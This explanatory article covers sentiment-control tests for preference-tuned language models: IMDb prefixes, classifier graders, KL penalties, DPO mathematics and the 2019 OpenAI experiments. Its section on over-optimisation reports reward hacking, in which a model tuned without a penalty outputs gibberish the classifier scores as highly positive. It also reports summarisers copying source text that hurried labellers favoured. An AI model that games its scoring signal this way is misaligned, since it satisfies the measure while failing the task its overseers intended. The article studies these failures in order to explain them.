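# Sentiment control as a test of preference-tuned text generation

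## What is a sentiment-control test made of?

In a sentiment-control test, researchers train a language model to write more positively and then measure how much its tone has changed. Usually, the model receives the first few words of a movie review and continues them. A sentiment classifier, a program that estimates whether a text is favourable or unfavourable, then scores the result. Researchers use the test mainly to compare methods of preference tuning, which adjust a model according to judgements about which of two outputs is better. Sentiment control is also a research topic in its own right, and *How to Control Sentiment in Text Generation* (Lorandi and Belz, 2023) surveys its techniques as a branch of controllable text generation.

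Here is an invented example, with invented scores.

| | Text | Probability of "positive" | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | The second half of this film | | |
| Continuation before tuning | drags badly, and I was looking at my watch long before the end. | 0.04 | −3.2 |
| Continuation after tuning | is even better than the first, and I was sorry when it ended. | 0.98 | +3.9 |

The opening words are the *prefix*, and the text a model adds is the *continuation*. The model before preference tuning is the *reference model*, and the model after it is the *tuned model*. A single comparison like this one is very weak evidence, because both models generate words partly at random and the reference model would sometimes have praised the film too. Researchers therefore average over many prefixes. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used 2,048.

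### How a model continues a text, and how training changes it

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model that most of these tests use, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A sampling program draws one token according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

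An untuned model gives both "drags" and "is" some chance of following "The second half of this film". Tuning for positive sentiment only has to make praise more probable, not teach the model how to praise a film. Zhang and colleagues start from the premise that the untuned model can already produce the wanted behaviour, but does so unreliably.

Training for the test usually has two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which researchers continue training a general language model on example texts, raising the probability of each token that comes next in them. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, did this to GPT-2-large with movie reviews, so that the model would continue a prefix with something like a review rather than a news story. The choice of examples already affects tone. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) describes fine-tuning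 a Gemma model (one of Google's open models) on positive reviews only, so the model leaned towards praise before preference training began.

The second stage, preference tuning, trains the language model on comparisons rather than on example answers to imitate. In each comparison, a person or a program marks which of two continuations of the same prefix is better, and the two continuations form a *preference pair*. One method first trains a separate network, the reward model, to predict these choices. It then uses a reinforcement-learning algorithm, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), to train the language model to write text for which the reward model outputs a higher number, the *reward*. Rafailov and colleagues introduced a shorter method, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the pairs with a classification loss.

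Both routes usually assume that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which every continuation has a hidden score and the probability of preferring A to B is 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)). This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when A leads by two points.

### What a sentiment classifier puts out

A binary sentiment classifier reads a text and computes two raw numbers, called logits, one for "negative" and one for "positive". Hugging Face's tutorial *Tune GPT2 to generate positive reviews* shows them for two sentences. For "this movie was really bad!!", the negative logit is 2.34 and the positive logit is −2.73. For "this movie was really good!!", the negative logit is −2.29 and the positive logit is 2.56.

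Subtracting the negative logit from the positive one gives the log odds, the natural logarithm of how many times likelier "positive" is than "negative". The log odds are about −5.1 for the first sentence and +4.9 for the second. The logistic function, which also appears in the Bradley-Terry model, converts them into probabilities of "positive", here 0.6% and 99.2%. The label is "positive" if the probability is above one half and "negative" if it is below.

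Experiments differ in which of these quantities they use as the reward. Hugging Face uses the raw positive logit. Zhang and colleagues use the probability of "positive" minus the probability of "negative", which runs from −1 to 1. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* uses the same quantity, written as 2(p − 0.5). A score of 0.9 means a 95% probability of "positive" on that scale, 90% if the score is itself a probability, and only 71% if it is a log odds. A rise from 98% to 99.8% barely changes the probability but raises the log odds from 3.9 to 6.2, so training on log odds still rewards a model for making strong praise more effusive.

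The most common classifier in this literature is SiEBERT, a version of the RoBERTa-large language model. Its model card, *sentiment roberta large english*, accompanies a 2020 paper by Heitmann, Siebert and colleagues. They trained it on 15 collections of reviews, tweets and other English texts. It correctly labels 96.0% of held-out reviews from the movie-review collection that also supplies the prefixes. People wrote those reviews, so this figure doesn't measure the classifier's accuracy on text written by language models.

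### Where the reviews come from

That collection is the IMDb dataset, which Maas, Daly and colleagues released in 2011 with their paper *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis*. They meant it as a benchmark for classifying reviews, and researchers later used it for generating them too.

The README file for the data, *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, describes 50,000 labelled reviews, half for training and half for testing, with equal numbers of positive and negative ones. Maas and colleagues based the labels on the reviewers' own IMDb ratings, from one to ten stars, rather than having people read and label the reviews. They labelled reviews with four stars or fewer negative and those with seven or more positive, and left reviews with five or six stars out of the labelled set. The dataset also has 50,000 unlabelled reviews, which can have any rating.

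The README doesn't explain why the middle ratings were dropped, but it was probably because a benchmark with two categories needs texts whose category few people would dispute. A reviewer who awards five stars out of ten has usually found something to like and something to dislike. The project page, Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, describes the remaining reviews as "highly polar". *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues, 2022) mentions a third, neutral label at one point, but the labelled data contain none.

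The collection also has no more than 30 reviews of any film, because ratings of the same film tend to agree, and no film appears in both the training half and the test half. If films appeared in both halves, a classifier could score well by memorising that reviews naming a certain actor or character are usually negative.

A sentiment-control test uses this material in a way its makers did not plan for, keeping only the opening of each review and discarding the rest, including the stars. Rafailov and colleagues kept between two and eight tokens, which seldom reveal what the reviewer thought. Ramamurthy and colleagues kept up to 64, by which point a reviewer may already have condemned the film, and the model still had to continue as positively as possible. In the Hugging Face tutorial, the classifier scores the prefix and continuation together, so with a longer prefix, more of the score comes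 from words the model did not write.

The classifier's training data also differ from the text it scores. It learned from whole reviews by people with firm opinions. The tutorial's continuations are 4 to 16 tokens long, and many fragments that short contain no opinion.

### One classifier, three jobs

A classifier can do three jobs in these experiments. It can label the preference pairs by marking the continuation it rates as more likely to be positive. It can supply the reward that training tries to raise. It can also be the *grader*, which scores the continuations at the end. One classifier need not do all three jobs, but it often does more than one, as these runs from the experiments above show.

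| Run | Labels the pairs | Supplies the reward | Grades the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, DPO | SiEBERT | no separate reward | SiEBERT |
| Rafailov and colleagues, PPO with a learned reward | SiEBERT | a network trained on SiEBERT's choices | SiEBERT |
| Rafailov and colleagues, PPO with the "ground truth" reward | no pairs | SiEBERT | SiEBERT |
| Hugging Face, PPO | no pairs | a small classifier trained on IMDb | the same classifier |
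| Ramamurthy and colleagues, PPO | no pairs | a small classifier trained on IMDb | the same classifier, and human raters |

The learned reward in the second row is a separate network from the grader, but its sentiment preferences come entirely from SiEBERT's preference labels. An *independent grader* is one that played no part in producing the training signal, directly or indirectly. The human raters are the only independent grader in the table.

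What a result means depends on whether the same score is used for both training and evaluation. In the Hugging Face tutorial, where it is, the average score on a sample of 16 prefixes rose from 0.16 before tuning to 1.69 after it. This shows that PPO raised the score it was set to raise. Readers would probably also find the new continuations warmer, but the score alone cannot establish that.

Classifiers that label pairs also differ in how closely they imitate a person. Rafailov and colleagues always label the higher-scoring continuation as preferred. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* adds Gumbel noise to a RoBERTa classifier's scores before choosing the label, to imitate a human labeller who is not always consistent. The resulting choices follow the Bradley-Terry probabilities. At the noise's standard scale, a continuation with the best possible score of 1 would lose to one with the worst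 possible score of −1 about one time in eight. A separate reward model then trains on 10,000 of these simulated choices, so it has to recover the classifier's preferences from noisy labels, as a reward model for human preferences must.

### Why sentiment

OpenAI researchers were already using positive sentiment to test learning from human preferences in 2019, and the choice has several practical advantages. The labels don't require human judges. Rafailov and colleagues built six preference pairs for each of 25,000 prefixes, which gave them 150,000 labels without any human judgement. Training is also fast. The run in Hugging Face's tutorial takes about two hours on one older graphics processor. Each run in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) took between a few minutes and an hour. The researchers could therefore repeat one experiment 30 times and another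 80 times with fresh data to see how much of a difference was due to chance, which few people could do with a large model.

The results are also easy to judge. Anyone can see which of two continuations is friendlier, while comparing two summaries of a long post requires reading the post first.

For those who study training methods, the main attraction of the sentiment test is that the reward is known. Researchers declare the classifier's output to be the target, so they can compute exactly how much reward each method obtains. When the target is people's preferences, nobody can write down the function that produces them, and a disappointing result may be due to the reward model, the optimiser or the labels. Rafailov and colleagues give this as the reason they could measure reward directly on movie reviews but had to use GPT-4 as a substitute for human evaluators on summaries and dialogue.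 They call the classifier the "ground truth", which is accurate only in the sense that it defines what the experiment rewards.

These advantages remain even though the models are outdated. GPT-2-large was far behind the best systems long before 2026, but Han and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues still used it for this test. A weak model that everyone else has also used is often good enough for comparing training methods.

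### Drift from the reference model, and what the score stands for

A model could score very well on sentiment alone by answering every prefix with the same sentence of praise. Researchers therefore also measure how far tuning has moved the model, usually with *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler). The tuned model writes many continuations, and the natural logarithm of each one's probability under the reference model is subtracted from the natural logarithm of its probability under the tuned model. The KL divergence is the average of these differences, measured in nats. It is zero when the two models give every continuation the same probability, and it grows as the tuned model comes to favour text that the reference model would rarely have written. If each continuation the tuned model wrote were exactly twice as probable under it as under the reference model, the divergence would be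 0.69 nats, the natural logarithm of 2. Most methods subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward during training, so a gain in sentiment helps only if it exceeds the penalty for the drift it causes.

KL divergence does not measure the score's *construct validity*, a term from psychological testing for how well a measurement captures the concept it is supposed to capture. The concept here is the sentiment that a reader would find in a continuation. The score approximates it indirectly, because the classifier learned from labels based on star ratings. Those ratings recorded what a reviewer thought of a film, which is related to how the review sounds but not the same.

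Some continuations express no sentiment. Ramamurthy and colleagues print an example from a model tuned for positive sentiment, in which a plot summary continues with a sister "who was apparently kidnapped but who turns out to be a man". The text gives no opinion of the film, but a binary classifier still scores it somewhere between positive and negative.

The same experiment offers some direct evidence on validity, for a small GPT-2 model in 2022. PPO with a limit on KL divergence raised average sentiment from 0.49 to 0.60 on the classifier's scale from 0 to 1. Human raters, who gave 300 ratings to each model, also found the tuned model's text more positive on average, with scores rising from 3.10 to 3.58 on their own scale. But they agreed poorly about individual continuations. On a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, they reached 0.13 for the untuned model and 0.12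 for the tuned one.

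## How was positive sentiment first used to test learning from human preferences?

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI trained GPT-2 to continue passages of fiction more cheerfully, using paid labellers' choices as the training signal. They had reason to expect, from an earlier OpenAI result, that this would take very few labels.

### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a language model on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The model was a recurrent network, an older design that reads text in order and keeps a running summary of it, in this case as 4,096 numbers called units. It was trained only to predict the next byte (roughly the next character), without sentiment labels. Radford and colleagues then fitted a simple classifier to the units, using labelled sentences from movie reviews. The classifier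 labelled 91.8% of test sentences correctly, compared with 90.2% for the best earlier system. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), it matched one earlier system with 11 labelled sentences and the best one with 232, whereas both of those systems had used 6,920.

Much of the useful information was in a single unit. A threshold on that unit alone classified 92.30% of IMDb test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. Radford and colleagues could also use the unit to control the sentiment of the reviews the model generated. Fixing it at +1 produced favourable reviews, and fixing it at −1 produced unfavourable ones with some stray praise. They suspected that the praise reflected the training data, which had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star ones. Their best guess was that the unit had formed because a reviewer's sentiment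 helps predict the reviewer's next words.

The evidence doesn't fully support the nickname "sentiment neuron". In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) deleted the unit and retrained the classifier. Accuracy on IMDb fell only from 92.28% to 91.77%, and on a set of short movie reviews it rose slightly. Classifiers built on 100 randomly chosen units usually beat the sentiment neuron. Donnelly and Roegiest also added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every short review, which cut the full classifier's accuracy from 92% to 52%, about chance. A sentiment classifier that does very well on ordinary text can therefore fail when a person or a training process has altered the text.

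Neither finding undermines the result that mattered for preference learning, that a model trained only to predict text needs few labels to tell praise from complaint. But that result came from reviews, and Radford and colleagues warned that it depended on the training text. They thought it unrealistic to expect a model trained on novels to capture the exact sentiment of a review. The reverse mismatch arose two years later, when a classifier trained on reviews was used to judge the sentiment of novels.

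### A classifier in place of the labeller

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon, Radford and colleagues first used positive sentiment to test learning from human preferences. Until then, researchers had tested this kind of learning mostly in simulated settings such as Atari games. Ziegler and colleagues wanted to try it on language because people usually express complicated wishes in words.

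The researchers used a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters and first fine-tuned it on BookCorpus, a collection of books, most commonly romance and fantasy. Each prefix was an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from a book, much longer than the two to eight tokens used in the later movie-review test. The model added 24 tokens, which is about a sentence. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.7, dividing the model's logits by 0.7 before turning them into probabilities, which makes likely tokens even more likely. The reward depended on the prefix and continuation together, so more than half of the scored text came from the book.

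Before relying on human labellers, "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" tested its method on a mock task with a smaller GPT-2 of 124 million parameters. The true reward was the log odds of positive sentiment, as given by a small classifier trained to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. A simulated labeller always chose the continuation with the higher log odds. A reward model learned from these choices, and PPO then trained GPT-2 to raise the reward model's output. For comparison, PPO also trained GPT-2 directly on the log odds.

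Direct training used the classifier's score for each of the two million continuations in a run. Training with a reward learned from 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices worked nearly as well, and early on it sometimes progressed faster than training with the classifier's score. The researchers ran each version five times and aimed for a KL divergence of 8 nats.

Because they knew the true reward, they could also use a formula for the optimal tuned model to estimate the highest score any model could reach at a given divergence. After two million continuations, PPO was still well short of that score, but longer training closed most of the gap. These findings about optimising a score show that the method can recover a known reward from a limited number of choices. They don't draw on any reader's opinion of the text.

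### Asking people

For the human task, workers hired through the company Scale AI replaced the simulated labeller. They saw an excerpt with four possible continuations and chose the most "positive and happy" one. Their instructions were to weigh how the characters and narrator seemed to feel and what feeling the events and descriptions suggested, and to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if its attitude was positive. They also learned from about 50 examples that the researchers had labelled.

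An earlier version asked labellers to rate continuations from 1 to 10, but two good labellers often used the scale differently, and their standards drifted as the model's writing changed. Asking them to choose the best of several continuations avoids both problems. Showing four at a time also lets labellers judge more text for each excerpt they read.

The reward model started as a copy of the language model with a new final layer that produced one number. Training fitted it to an extension of the Bradley-Terry model from two options to four:

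probability of choosing continuation i = e^(score of i) / (sum of e^(score) over all four)

If all four scores are equal, each continuation has a 25% chance. If one score is a point higher than the other three, which are equal, that continuation's chance is about 48%, and if it is two points higher, the chance is about 71%. After training, the researchers rescaled the scores so that those for the reference model's text had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

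PPO then trained the language model on this quantity:

score − β × ln(probability under the tuned model / probability under the reference model)

The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, and β sets how strongly drift from the reference model is penalized. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at different divergences, which made them hard to compare. The researchers therefore set a target, 10 nats for sentiment, and used a controller that raised β when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below, by at most 2% per update. At 10 nats, a typical continuation from the tuned model is about 22,000 times as probable under that model as under the reference model, which is a factor of only about 1.5 per token when spread evenly over 24 tokens.

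The KL penalty was also part of the task's definition. The labellers were instructed to judge only style, so Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep continuations coherent and on topic.

Each comparison of two models used 1,024 excerpts from the BookCorpus test set. For each excerpt, three labellers saw two continuations from each model, in random order, and the majority decided which model won. The "human-trained" model in the table learned from 5,000 choices, each among four continuations from the reference model.

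| Human-trained model compared with | Human-trained preferred | Other preferred |
|---|---|---|
| The untuned model | 88% | 12% |
| A model trained on the Amazon classifier's score | 77% | 23% |
| A model trained on 20,000 choices | 48% | 52% |
| A model trained on 5,000 choices collected as training went on | 50% | 50% |

The paper's introduction gives the first figure as 86%, apparently by mistake, and other writers sometimes repeat that number. In the results, 86% belongs to a companion task in which labellers rewarded vivid physical description. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), also gives 88% for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness.

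The last two rows show that the task needed little data. Four times as many labels brought no clear gain, and neither did new labels on the tuned model's own writing. Even 2,500 labels gave good results for sentiment. Ziegler and colleagues suggested the sentiment neuron as a possible explanation. If a language model already represents sentiment, the labels only have to identify that representation.

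Random sampling of the 1,024 excerpts could shift the percentages by about three points at most. Differences between training runs probably matter more. The researchers lacked the resources to repeat the human experiments often enough to estimate these differences, so they left error bars off their graph.

### Why did readers prefer the human-trained model to the classifier-trained one?

The 77% result shows that the Amazon classifier was a poor substitute for these labellers, but it does not establish that human feedback beats a classifier, because the evaluation favoured the human-trained model. The labellers who graded both models came from the same workforce that had supplied the human-trained model's training signal, and they followed the same instructions. They were independent only of the classifier-trained model. Ziegler and colleagues called this kind of evaluation "perilous". The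 result shows that the human-trained model learned what the labellers choose, which may include quirks of the labelling process as well as sentiment.

The classifier had also learned a different concept. It detects whether a customer is satisfied, whereas the labellers were looking for happy people and events. In one excerpt in the paper's appendix, a woman called Ailia stands up as calmly as she can in front of a man called Gunnar. The classifier-trained model continues, "I love this. I love this whole room. I'm going to enjoy it," which reads like a hotel review. The human-trained model has Gunnar smile at her. In another excerpt, three people walk into a police station, and one of the classifier-trained model's continuations has a boy report a kidnapping.

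The appendix prints nine continuations from each model, for three randomly chosen excerpts. Someone smiles or has a great smile in seven of the nine from the human-trained model, two from the classifier-trained model and none from the untuned model. The sample is small, but the pattern fits later research on sentiment in fiction. *Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts* (2025) describes literary language as using fewer emotionally charged words than other text and relying more on concrete descriptions of objects and situations, which sentiment models often miss. A smile is one such description. The labellers' choices trained the reward model to score smiles highly, whereas product reviews would have given the classifier little basis for doing so.

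The smiles also count slightly against the human-trained model. A reader would agree that a page on which everyone smiles is happy, but might still find it bad fiction. The labellers were not told to penalise repetition and saw only one short passage at a time.

The two rewards differed in more than the kind of text and the concept. The classifier was a small network trained only on reviews, while the human reward model began as a copy of a 774-million-parameter language model already trained on thousands of novels' worth of prose. The labellers had also learned to reject explicit content, which a review classifier isn't trained to detect. A fairer test of people against classifiers would have included a classifier trained on fiction labelled for mood. Without one, we can't tell how much each of these differences contributed to the 77%.

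Training on the classifier probably made the text somewhat happier. If the Bradley-Terry model fits these comparisons, the 88% and 77% results imply that the classifier-trained model would beat the untuned one about 69% of the time. This estimate is rough because the results are majority votes, but it suggests that the Amazon score partly carried over to fiction.

Classifiers for fiction have improved since 2019. *Distilling Literary Sentiment from LLM Annotations into an Ordinal BERT Model* (2026) describes small models trained on a large language model's ratings of sentences from many literary works. They were tested on 1,923 human-rated sentences from Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. On a scale where 0 means no relation to the human ranking and 1 means the same ranking, the two best small models scored 0.58 and 0.59, and the large model scored 0.60. Comparing human labels with a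 classifier like this would be a harder test of the labels than comparing them with the 2019 classifier. However, people rated only 305 of the sentences as clearly positive or negative, since most single sentences in a novel express little sentiment.

### How far did the labellers agree?

Ziegler and colleagues later checked the quality of their labels using 100 questions that five labellers had each answered. Two of the researchers also answered these questions.

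| Who is compared | How often both chose the same continuation of four |
|---|---|
| Random choices | 25% |
| Two labellers | 38% |
| A researcher and a labeller | 44% |
| Two researchers | 62% |

(The main text of the paper gives 38% as the agreement between researchers and labellers. The table in its appendix, which also has margins of error, assigns that figure to pairs of labellers.)

Labellers would agree 38% of the time if they all made the same choice on about one question in six and guessed on the others. Corrected for chance, that agreement is 0.17 out of 1, nearly as low as the agreement among Ramamurthy and colleagues' raters. The researchers' own agreement of 62% corrects to 0.49, so the labellers' training or care explains part of the disagreement. The rest seems to come from the task, since all the continuations in this check came from the untuned model and choosing the happiest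 of four fairly neutral sentences is often arbitrary.

The labels were unreliable, but they still produced a model that won 88% of its comparisons. Random errors tend to cancel out over 5,000 choices, while a shared preference for positive text adds up. The final comparisons were also easier to judge, because tuning had made the difference in tone much larger.

Errors in the same direction don't cancel out, as the same paper's summarisation experiments show. The researchers also trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, using 60,000 human choices per task. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit, but the researchers thought the human-written summaries conveyed the main message better. The tuned model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which kept it accurate. Of 30 news summaries, 29 contained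 only supported statements, compared with 6 of 30 for the untuned model. Labellers preferred a copy of the source's first three sentences to the tuned model's summary in 60% of comparisons on news and 55% on Reddit. OpenAI concluded that hurried labellers had probably been choosing copied text because it is quick to check. When the same people provide the training labels and grade the results, their grades can share a weakness with the training signal, just as a classifier's can.

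### Gibberish, and a reversed sign

Ziegler and colleagues also ran the mock task without the KL penalty. The tuned model reached average log odds of about +8, or a 99.97% probability of "positive". The paper prints two continuations for each of three unrelated excerpts, and all six are the same string, which begins "These These These sound flowed instantly". In a second version that also rewarded varied word choices, the model scored just as well and produced more varied nonsense that kept repeating the phrase "Love this ride".

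The Amazon classifier was trained only to separate favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, not to give nonsense a low score. Without the penalty, PPO could search all possible strings of tokens for the highest score, and the highest-scoring strings were far from anything a reviewer would write. This is the paper's plainest example of over-optimisation, with the score rising while the sentiment a reader would find disappears. Later researchers have found subtler cases.

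Another failure came from a bug, introduced while the researchers were reorganising their code, that reversed the sign of the reward, so that training favoured whatever the labellers liked least. This would normally produce incoherent text, presumably because the KL penalty is part of the reward and reversing it rewards drifting away from natural language. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty itself, so the two reversals cancelled for the penalty. Training therefore kept the model close to natural language while pushing it towards the lowest scores.

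Those scores belonged to explicit content rather than sad stories, because the labellers had followed the instruction to rate such content very low. The model soon wrote nothing but sexually explicit text, however innocent the excerpt. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only when it had finished. They suggested giving labellers a way to halt training, similar to the cord that any worker at a Toyota factory can pull to stop the production line.

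The accident gives some evidence that the reward model's lowest scores reflected the instruction about offensive content as well as sadness. Normal training moves the language model away from low-scoring text, and average scores would not have revealed this.

### Can others reproduce the result?

In Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), Huang, Liu and von Werra rebuilt the sentiment and descriptiveness experiments in newer software. Reward rose during training almost exactly as it did with OpenAI's code. Part of OpenAI's original data had been lost or corrupted, so they used a similar copy of BookCorpus. The settings they examined had a target divergence of 6 nats on sentiment, compared with 10 in the original paper, which made the test milder.

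Following the paper was not enough to match the curves. Adam, the standard algorithm for updating a network's weights, handles one small constant differently in the two software libraries, and the newer library's version made the first updates much larger. Early in training, the probability of one token grew by a factor of 1.8, compared with at most 1.2 in the original. The effect was worse in a larger GPT-2, where one sentiment run reached a divergence of 17.5 nats. A custom version of Adam, written to match the older library, made the early updates consistent with the original's.

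Huang and colleagues reproduced the rise in reward, which again only shows that training raised a score. They did not repeat the human comparisons, so the 88% and 77% figures are still based on the 2019 labellers' judgements.

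## How is the movie-review test run, step by step?

Rafailov and colleagues ran the best-known version of the test in their 2023 paper introducing DPO. It keeps the idea of the 2019 experiments on fiction but uses movie reviews instead of novels and a classifier instead of hired labellers.

### From reviews to preference pairs

The first step is to fine-tune GPT-2-large on IMDb reviews. Rafailov and colleagues say in the main text that they trained until convergence, but in the appendix that they made one pass over a subset of the reviews. Anyone repeating the experiment has to choose between the two, and the choice matters because the resulting reference model generates all the later training examples and drift is measured from it. They used GPT-2-large for the text and SiEBERT for the rewards because the smaller default models produced poor text and somewhat inaccurate rewards.

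Next they sampled four continuations of each of the 25,000 short prefixes from the reference model and scored them with SiEBERT. Four continuations make the six pairs per prefix (4 × 3 / 2). The example below uses the prefix "The second half of this film", with invented continuations and scores.

| Continuation | Probability of "positive" | Pairs won | Pairs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| is even better than the first, and I was sorry when it ended. | 0.98 | 3 | 0 |
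| has some lovely scenes between the two sisters. | 0.93 | 2 | 1 |
| takes place mostly on a boat. | 0.55 | 1 | 2 |
| drags badly, and I was looking at my watch long before the end. | 0.04 | 0 | 3 |

The pairs keep only the order of the scores. The top two continuations differ by so little that readers might rank them either way, yet that pair counts as much as the pair of the best and the worst. The labels also contain no noise, so the top continuation always beats the second. If the log odds were the hidden scores in the Bradley-Terry model, it would win only about 79% of the time.

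### What the DPO loss does with a pair

DPO has the same goal as PPO, a high reward after the KL penalty, whose strength is β. For any reward, the model that best achieves this has a known form:

tuned probability = reference probability × e^(reward / β) / Z

Z makes the probabilities of all possible continuations of the prefix add up to one. If β is 0.1 and one continuation scores 0.5 higher than another, the ratio of their probabilities grows by a factor of e^5, or about 148.

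The formula is hard to use directly, because computing Z means adding up a term for every possible continuation. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving for the reward:

reward = β × ln(tuned probability / reference probability) + β × ln Z

Both continuations in a pair have the same prefix and therefore the same Z, so Z disappears when one reward is subtracted from the other. The Bradley-Terry model needs only that difference. Substituting it gives the DPO loss for one pair, where σ is the logistic function:

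loss = −ln σ(β × [log ratio of preferred continuation − log ratio of rejected continuation])

Each log ratio is ln(tuned probability / reference probability), which measures how much more probable training has made that continuation. The log ratio times β serves as a reward, so no separate reward model is needed.

Suppose that partway through training, a pair has these invented values:

| | Preferred | Rejected |
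|---|---|---|
| Log probability under the reference model | −40 | −36 |
| Log probability under the tuned model | −38 | −39 |
| Log ratio | +2 | −3 |
| Log ratio × β, with β = 0.1 | +0.2 | −0.3 |

The difference in the last row is 0.5. The logistic function converts it to 0.62, the tuned model's implied probability for the correct choice, and the loss is 0.47. When training began, the two models were identical, so both log ratios were zero, the implied probability was 0.5 and the loss was 0.69.

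The next update makes the preferred continuation more probable and the rejected one less so. Its size is proportional to 1 − 0.62, or 0.38, so pairs have less influence as the model learns to order them correctly. Rafailov and colleagues think this weighting is important. They tried unlikelihood training, a simpler method without the weighting, on summaries of Reddit posts, and the model produced long strings of the word "when". They still included that method in the movie-review comparison, which suggests that movie reviews are the more forgiving task.

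β determines how far the model has to move. For the implied probability to reach 88%, the difference in the last row must be 2. With β at 0.1, this takes a gap of 20 nats between the two log ratios, and with β at 1 it takes only 2.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two log ratios. If they were −1 and −6 instead of +2 and −3, the loss would be the same, even though the preferred continuation would be less probable than before training. DPO can therefore lower its loss while making both continuations less probable and shifting probability to other text.

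Because SiEBERT's labels are noise-free, the same continuation wins every time. A wider gap therefore always lowers the loss, and the amount of drift depends partly on when training stops. If the weaker continuation sometimes won, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, there would be a best size for the gap. The proof that DPO finds the best model for a given reward also assumes Bradley-Terry choices, so it doesn't apply here, and DPO's performance on this test has to be measured.

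### Scoring the tuned model

At the default batch size of 64 pairs, one pass through the data takes about 2,300 steps. Rafailov and colleagues did 22 training runs across all methods, including DPO with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5. Every 100 steps, they had the model continue a set of test prefixes and recorded SiEBERT's average score and the KL divergence from the reference model.

The researchers built PPO's reward model from GPT-2-large, trained it for three passes over the same pairs, and kept the version that best predicted held-out labels. DPO earned more reward than PPO at a given divergence, but that reward was SiEBERT's score. The paper's human raters judged only Reddit summaries, not the movie reviews.

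### What a short prefix leaves open

A prefix such as "This movie" contains no opinion, so researchers use the reference model's mix of praise and criticism as the baseline for measuring the effect of tuning.

A prefix that doesn't reveal the reviewer's opinion also makes better training data. Suppose the reference model praises the film half the time. On average, three of the six pairs will then contain one positive and one negative continuation, and only one prefix in eight will have four continuations that are all positive or all negative. If the prefix reveals the opinion and 85% of continuations agree with it, the average falls to about one and a half mixed pairs in six, and just over half of the prefixes have none. Most of the labeled pairs then differ only in their degree of praise or criticism.

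The 85% figure is realistic for longer prefixes. In *PREADD*, Pei, Yang and Klein (2023) gave a language model the first 32 tokens of IMDb reviews. A classifier rated the model's unsteered continuations negative after only 16.8% of positive prefixes and positive after only 14.1% of negative ones.

The average can hide this. With equal numbers of positive and negative openings, those figures imply that about 49% of all continuations were positive. The untuned model of Ramamurthy and colleagues, who also used long prefixes, likewise averaged 0.49. A baseline near one half can therefore come from a model that is about equally likely to continue any prefix positively or negatively, or from one that strongly favors positive continuations for about half the prefixes and negative ones for the rest. Tuning only has to shift the odds in the first case, but in the second it has to make the model's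 continuations contradict half of the prefixes.

### Longer prefixes and requests to change sides

In the test by Ramamurthy and colleagues, GPT-2 added 48 tokens to prefixes of up to 64 tokens. Their settings cut overlong text on the left, so a longer prefix would keep only its last 64 tokens. The text given to the model might then begin in the middle of an argument or a plot summary.

They also tried plain imitation by fine-tuning GPT-2 only on positive reviews, which raised the average score by just 0.05, to 0.54. Imitation may be a weak method, but a small gain would also be expected if long prefixes largely determine what comes next. To catch models that raise their sentiment scores by writing badly, the researchers also measured perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to a language model.

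Pei and colleagues made the conflict with the prefix the whole point of their test. They took 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, cut each to 32 tokens, and asked for 64 more tokens with the opposite sentiment. Their method, PREADD, changes how the model picks its words and leaves its weights alone, so it is not preference tuning. At each step, the model computes the probability of the next token twice, once from the review alone and once with a sentence in front announcing that the text is very positive (or very negative). PREADD then exaggerates the difference:

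new probability ∝ (probability with the sentence)^α × (probability without it)^(1 − α)

Setting α to 1 gives ordinary prompting. Pei and colleagues set it to 2, so a token whose probability rises from 2% to 4% when the sentence is added gets 0.04² / 0.02, or 8%, before the program rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

On negative openings, 62.4% of PREADD's continuations were positive, compared with 36.5% for ordinary prompting. Pei and colleagues graded the continuations with a BERT classifier they had fine-tuned on IMDb. PREADD doesn't use a classifier, so the grader was independent of it, though not a human reader.

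One of the negative openings describes a film bought as a joke and calls it "barely watchable". In PREADD's continuation, the reviewer criticises the acting, then decides that the film was "so cringe it was good" and praises its humour. This is a sensible way to make the review positive, but few reviewers change their minds so abruptly. Perplexity on the negative openings rose from 49.6 without steering to 67.1 with PREADD. Some loss of predictability is unavoidable because the task requires positive text, which seldom follows such an opening.

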